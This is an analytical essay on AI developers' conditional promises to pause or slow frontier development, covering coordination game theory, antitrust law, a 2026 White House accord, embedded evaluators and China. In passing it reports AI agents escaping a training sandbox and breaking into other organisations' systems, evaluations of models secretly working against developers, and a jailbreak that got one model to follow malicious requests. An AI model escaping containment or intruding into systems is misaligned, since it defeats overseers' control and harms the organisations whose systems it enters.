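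OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of how it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles* in April, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman now expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could describe a joint pause, but he did not say what would start one or promise to take part.

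OpenAI had more to lose by stepping aside in 2026 than in 2018, which may explain why Altman dropped the clause. His fear of concentrated power may also have played a part, since helping a single project win would concentrate power in that project. Euronews quotes him writing on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the solution is for no one to have the ring.

In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a condition that works in the opposite direction. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards, lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with such capabilities but without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more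 protective than the rival. A group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

The argument for this clause is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm when people can get the same dangerous help from another. That is reasonable for one company, but several companies could follow the same rule. If five developers each have safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and one cuts its own to 3, the average falls to 7.8. If the other four then lower theirs to 4, each still has stronger safeguards than the first company, but the average is 3.8. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI considered how the other companies were likely to react.

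Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published the new version. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed the same limits on the clause's use. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. In the threshold model, Anthropic was claiming to be an instigator, at least once its models became dangerous enough.

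Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

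Expectations about rivals were only part of the reason for the change. In a post explaining it, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that some of the safeguards it might later need could be impossible for one company to put in place. As an example, it cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called protecting models from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Even a company that trusted all its rivals would face some of these difficulties.

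Anthropic replaced its old promise with three conditional ones. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
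| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies in a close race that includes a careless competitor. Anthropic may well be in such a race, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would then be free to continue, although it might choose not to.

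Losing an instigator also affects the other companies. In the earlier example of five developers, B and C could start a wider slowdown together only because A was already slowing. If A adopts E's threshold and waits for all four others, too few companies are slowing for B and C to join. No group smaller than all five would then be stable, because each smaller group would include a company that still needed at least one more participant.

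Reactions to the new policy were divided. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than commitments Anthropic would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

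The change was embarrassing, and a company gains little by admitting that it will not stop alone, so other developers had good reason to believe the admission.

### The June 2026 statement

Anthropic made its best-known conditional statement on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The essay is mostly about how much of Anthropic's work its AI now does, but near the end it proposes building systems that would let developers verify that others had slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, Favaro and Clark wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

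Anthropic therefore set two conditions, the first of which required technology that did not yet exist. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. They wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop on the same terms. It would also have to specify what triggered it, what lifted it and who adjudicated, but they did not suggest answers.

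They compared the task to verifying arms-control agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but thought AI developers did not have the decades those arrangements took to build. A single company could pause immediately, but they argued that this would mainly change who was in front. Clark told CNN that night that the car he was driving had a gas pedal but no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

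Some critics doubted the danger itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) covered the dispute over whether self-improvement was close. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research against the idea that self-improving software will become an all-powerful autonomous system. Someone who doubts the danger sees little benefit in a joint pause, so better verification would not change their mind.

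That same month, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called instead for mandatory testing and government power to block the release of dangerous models. It did not repeat the offer to slow down if rivals did.

### Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" about a joint pause in work on bigger models, which would let regulation catch up and society adjust. He added that he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that his dream had always been for developers to collaborate scientifically as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*). In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said of shortages slowing the industry that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

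By June he was talking more about governments. At Stanford he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The following month he proposed an American standards body that would see each new model 30 days before its launch (Semafor).

His July proposal would make coordination easier than his January answer would. In January he was answering a question about whether every other company was willing, which no single company can establish. A standards body could announce to all developers at once that it had found a danger, and each would know that the others had heard.

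Altman came closer to an offer in July, when he told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials, but he did not say what OpenAI would do if its rivals slowed. According to Axios, he also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, which makes the employees' letter look less independent of their employer.

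Mark Zuckerberg sounded much less willing to slow down when he complained in July about talk of doom. If he meant that Meta would carry on regardless of what others did, its refusal alone would defeat any plan that required every frontier developer to join.

### Scoring the statements

The table scores each statement from 0 to 2 on each of the five parts. A 2 means a rival could apply the wording as it stands, a 1 means the rival would have to guess at something important, and a 0 means the speaker left the part out. The scores are rough judgements.

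| Statement | Who acts | What they do | Checking | Who decides | How long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: assist a careful leader | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: loosen safeguards if a rival lacks them | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Hassabis, January 2026: "I think so" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic, February 2026: the two promises to delay | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
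| Anthropic, June 2026: pause if others verifiably do | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hassabis, July 2026: standards body and possible slowdown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Two written company policies have the highest scores, but each company decides for itself whether the condition holds. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information about its competitors and will have to use its best judgement. A high score also doesn't mean that a promise is good for safety. OpenAI's 2025 clause, for example, fairly clearly permits the company to do less.

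### Sincere promises that nobody acts on

Suppose each of the five developers in the earlier example publishes a sincere promise to slow down if enough rivals do. A, which no longer wants to go first, will slow once one other company has. B and C will slow once two others have, D once three have, and E once four have. All five could keep their promises by slowing together. But each promise takes effect only after rivals have slowed, and none has yet, so all five keep racing.

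Companies that are each waiting for rivals to slow down could break the deadlock by promising to slow on a common date if enough others had made the same promise by then. If five companies made this promise, even one that required four others to join would slow. Someone would have to count the promises, confirm that they covered the same kind of training run, and announce the date. The organisers of the march on Washington likewise count pledges before scheduling anything.

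Nobody could have counted the actual statements this way, because their terms differed. Hassabis, answering a question about the other big companies in the world, spoke of pausing work on bigger models. Anthropic referred to developers at or near the frontier, and spoke of slowing down or temporarily pausing. Even if both were sincere, DeepMind could still be waiting for Anthropic to stop while Anthropic waited for a way to check on DeepMind.

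### Whether such remarks mean anything

Sceptics can argue that the companies said these things because they lost nothing by saying them. The payoffs from the earlier assurance problem support this argument. A company that intends to race gets 3 if it persuades its rival to slow and 2 if it doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, those payoffs are 5 and 2. So even a company that doesn't intend to slow would like its rival to believe that it will, and the rival should discount such statements.

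Anthropic's own record gives sceptics further reasons for doubt. In February it withdrew a promise that might soon have forced it to stop, and in June it made a new one that could not take effect until somebody built a verification system. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that, days before the June statement, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Saying publicly that its AI might soon build its own successors could have impressed investors.

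That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that says it expects to halt work on its most valuable product might also alarm investors. The statements did put the companies' reputations at some risk. Campaigners keep quoting Hassabis's remark, and a company that refused to slow down after its stated conditions were met would look worse than one that had never made such a statement. But Anthropic adopted its February policy despite the anger over it, so companies evidently will sometimes accept damage to their reputations.

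A company could make its promise more believable by taking steps to support it before rivals respond. Anthropic said its institute would research verification and publish the results of its discussions with other companies. Opening its data centres to inspectors would be a stronger signal, since a company that planned to cheat would not want inspectors there.

OpenAI's first safety pause came from a rule that did not depend on rivals. The company's framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger. In August 2026 it said it had paused some training for two weeks after concluding that its unreleased Astra model posed a Critical cybersecurity risk (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). No company had by then announced that it was slowing because a competitor had. The comparison is a little unfair to conditional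 promises, since nobody had yet met their conditions, but OpenAI's pause suggests that a company will stop briefly without waiting for the others.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to pause

Precise promises also carry a legal risk. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines Anthropic's June offer under American competition law in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Lawfare, 2026).

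Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies to make contracts or conspire "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, because they are so likely to harm customers. Rival developers who agree to stop building and releasing models are, in form, limiting output.

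The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that has several versions. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety standards.

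| Version | How a pause comes about | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Lower than for a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
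| Formal agreement | The companies promise one another to pause | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |

A pause works better if companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating. As Felstead points out, these same features help prove that an illegal agreement exists. A set of matching promises that scored 10 on the five-part test would therefore give a prosecutor unusually good evidence. This gives companies an honest reason to keep their promises vague, which a company that never meant to slow down could use as an excuse.

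The companies would probably say that they were protecting the public. Engineers made this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings and other work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. A court might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to consider that even if the federal government did not sue, customers and individual states could, which could lead to years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

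The law is most lenient towards companies that slow down one at a time, each deciding for itself. In the original five-developer example, the agreement between B and C that got the others to slow down might be illegal.

Competition law matters for companies that would pause only with others, and Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law discourages them even from cooperation that a court might eventually allow. It cannot explain why companies did not pause alone, since they were always free to, and Anthropic did not mention it among its reasons for giving up its old promise.

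He discusses two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions had asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason. The guidelines would reduce the antitrust risk but not remove it, because states can bring their own cases.

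Congress could go further and require developers to stop when their models reached specified levels of capability. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also spare each company from guessing what its rivals would do, since every company it covered would have to stop at the same point. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. He wants a narrow antitrust exemption with strict conditions, because AI companies could use a general one as cover for ordinary collusion.

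## What the companies did after their leaders agreed, September to December 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival developers publicly backed slower AI development within nine hours of one another. Any of them who had been racing only because he expected the others to race now had a reason to reconsider. Their companies' actions over the next twelve weeks are therefore a test of whether agreement among leaders produces restraint.

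### Nine hours on a Saturday

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern and that Musk quoted it an hour later, writing "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Mark Zuckerberg was not among them.

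Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its work. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and thought that no promise to slow down could be verified without them. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News reported that he ranked these agreements from easiest to hardest, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and ending with a "speed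 limit" on models that improve themselves.

Anthropic bound itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone, and asked governments to make its rivals do the same. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything in their posts.

The promise to let in evaluators, which spread so quickly, was also the one that took the least time to keep, because it didn't require companies to delay a training run. Limits on pace would have slowed companies down, but they depended on governments, and President Trump rejected the idea within days. That night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This was a fair test, since Altman agreed that OpenAI did not need to wait for a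 law.

The leaders may also have been responding to politicians more than to one another. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. Every company faced that pressure at once, like the people in Weber's example who all open their umbrellas when it rains.

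### OpenAI's pause and the White House accord

OpenAI was the first company to stop any work. Later that month, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment where OpenAI was training it, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 28 September, it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI later said the training pause gave it time for safety and security work and came "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause was.

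The timing suggests that the escape caused the pause. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August after a security failure, before its leader had agreed with anyone about pacing, so the second pause does not show that the agreement changed the company's behaviour. Altman's words on 12 September may still have made this second, apparently broader pause harder to avoid, because his staff could quote them back to him.

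The next day, 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signers to set dates, Reuters reported. Each company is due to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of the month. Each is also expected to announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

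Unlike the companies' earlier conditional promises, the accord named the parties and gave them common dates, so nobody had to go first. It also covers Meta and xAI, whose heads had not offered to let evaluators in. But none of the dates concerns the pace of training, so every signer could meet all of them while speeding up, and each company chooses its own auditor. The six companies coordinated quickly once a government brought them together, but on measures that would not slow them down.

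### How far the evaluators have got

Anthropic had outside evaluators in place within five weeks of its promise. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was redacted.

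Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Its other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

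In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which had called for slower progress, and its publication speaks well of the access the company gave METR. But the estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after September, because it compares the company's pace with its pace a year earlier.

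OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on which staff they may talk to |
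| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The arrangement falls well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may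 say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but former insiders made similar complaints. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given what Altman had already promised.

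OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may have kept its word to the government while giving its rival less than it had promised, because the accord committed it to less than the pledge did.

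Neither Google, Meta nor xAI appears to have let in embedded evaluators by early December.

METR now works inside both leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. A shared auditor could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down, with less legal risk than a direct agreement. METR probably can't do this at present, because its staff at OpenAI are studying a single training run and another could start without their seeing it. Its staff at Anthropic might notice if a large run began early.

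### Anthropic's six weeks and its proposed law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. He said the delay was to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to better align its behaviour with human values and intentions, and that no incident had prompted it. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*).

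Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei thought other companies would find faults on a similar scale.

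If the leading American companies are about three months apart, the six-week delay uses up half of that gap. Amodei says that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, so it also uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, six weeks now bring roughly the progress that twelve weeks would have brought a year ago. But the delay applies only to pre-training, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

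Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company raised $81 billion in its share sale. One day's trading in a new stock may reflect many things, but the rise is some evidence against the view that shareholders will not tolerate a delay.

In the same essay Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the alignment, monitoring and security risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and independent auditors would check the assessments.
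2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement by making a company wait before it used a new model to help build the next one.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability, unless safety and security had improved to match.

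Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site with a poor reputation. Suppose a company produces a better model every 70 days, and each model can help with the next only after the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 84 days and slow progress by 17%, while a 60-day wait would slow it by 46% and a 90-day wait by 56%. These are upper limits, because staff would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. A company in an assurance problem would do this, but so might a company that wanted to look careful.

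Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect. He thinks a company could satisfy the rule with a risk report that reveals little, and that tests accomplish little unless somebody acts on the results.

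### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal that day, also based on principles for shared rules. They want limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be too far beyond human understanding for people to control. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main criterion for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models improve.

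OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. The company published its own scores over time despite their commercial sensitivity. For a fair comparison, every developer would have to test its models on the same text and keep that text out of its training data. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without greatly improving its text prediction, so a company could gain a good deal of capability without reaching the next threshold.

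Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. Its promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a particular system gave up control.

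OpenAI said it was increasingly making important safety decisions "without knowing" whether other developers followed comparable standards, and gave its September pause as an example. It paused despite this doubt about rivals, which is central to the assurance problem. The doubt may have made the pause shorter, though OpenAI did not say so.

Both proposals would hold a company at a capability threshold until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's would also limit how fast models can help build their successors, while OpenAI's would limit how far models may exceed human abilities. A government would have to combine the two or choose between them before it could tell the other developers what joining would require.

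### What each step cost, and who followed

| Step | Taken by | Response of rivals by 3 December | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, promised 12 September | Anthropic, unilaterally | Matched in words by OpenAI that day, and in part in November | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets, but no delay |
| Pause in training and evaluation, September | OpenAI, unilaterally | Unmatched at the time | "Real competitive cost", length not given |
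| GPT-6.1 Astra halted, 28 September | OpenAI, unilaterally | Unmatched | Income from a new model |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies together | Matched from the start | Auditors, controls and board reviews, but no delay |
| 14-day wait before new models help with research | Anthropic, unilaterally | Unmatched | Up to two weeks for each new frontier model |
| Pre-training delayed, announced 30 November | Anthropic, unilaterally | Unmatched after three days | At least six weeks |
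| Perplexity scores published, November | OpenAI, unilaterally | Unmatched | Sensitive information revealed to rivals |

Rivals matched the two steps that caused no delay, the evaluators and the accord, but not the delays to training. No one had time to respond in the three days after Anthropic's announcement, but in the ten weeks after OpenAI paused in September, no company announced that it had stopped because OpenAI had.

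Google is the clearest case of a company that carried on. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that led Amodei to call for pacing. These releases do not prove that Google trained faster, because work on the four models may have been well advanced by September. But Google could have held them back, as OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

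Musk's endorsement brought no stated change at xAI, and Meta's shared commitments were those of the accord.

### Whether any company slowed because another had

The best evidence of one company following another is that Altman promised evaluators within hours of Amodei, with no new facts about AI that morning to explain the timing. Competition for staff may explain the speed as well as expectations do. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. This can work even if the companies don't trust each other. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, giving other companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about them.

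The companies seem to have had their own reasons for the decisions that delayed their work. OpenAI paused after its own agent escaped. Amodei attributed Anthropic's delay to security and alignment and did not cite OpenAI's pause, although saying that restraint was spreading would have strengthened his case. OpenAI's pause may still have made Anthropic's delay easier, since losing six weeks matters less when the nearest rival has recently lost time too.

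The companies' behaviour fits the severity of their own failures, and the risk of being punished for them, better than the mere fact of having had an accident. Between July and September, according to KTVU's list, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. If accidents alone made companies hold back, Google would probably have done so after it disclosed three such break-ins on 18 September. OpenAI's accidents were the most alarming, and it faced the most pressure over them. In November California sued it, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control".

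Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain as accident or imitation. In February the company had given up its promise to pause alone, and in June it had said it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did. They had not done so by November, but Anthropic delayed a run anyway. Amodei presented the delay as a demonstration of his principles and hoped others would find it useful. He was therefore acting as an instigator, though only for a period short enough that Anthropic might keep its place among the leaders. The delay also met part of Sacks's challenge to act without the government, but Sacks still called the proposed law regulatory capture.

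Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend the delay, based on its own progress on safety. It has not asked OpenAI or Google to delay a run in return, or offered to wait longer if they do.

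## The expectation that China would not take part

Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all delayed a training run, developers in China could carry on. Opponents of a pause have made this objection since the 2023 letter, and some people who want to slow AI down worry about it too. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Chinese developers would not slow down.
2. They would then catch up with the American companies or overtake them.
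3. A Chinese lead would be worse than continuing the race.
4. A pause by Western companies alone would therefore be futile or harmful.

### Who makes the argument

In April 2023, Eric Schmidt said that a pause would "simply benefit China". That year, in an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes both Andreessen and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

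In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Dario Amodei accepts much of the argument, although he also thinks racing is dangerous. In January 2026 he described China as the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States" in AI, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). In his September essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world (The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026)). He then told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China chose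 not to slow down.

But he wants American companies to slow down while their government protects their lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Someone can therefore fear a Chinese lead and still favour slowing, as long as the American lead is large enough that the companies can give up part of it.

### Whether China would refuse

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's essay within two days. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition". In an editorial, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*).

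Much of this anger was about chips. Amodei had asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei proposed measures to slow China down while admitting that pacing would eventually need its cooperation. None of these critics said whether China would join a slowdown that bound both countries equally, and the American government had not proposed one. The Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", which assumes that the danger is real.

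Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule is close to the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei proposed in 2026. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed the Beijing statement and later the Statement on Superintelligence.

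Yao doesn't run an AI company, and the record of the Chinese companies is less encouraging. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter restrictions on them, but a developer that does little safety testing would probably see less use for the extra time a pause would provide.

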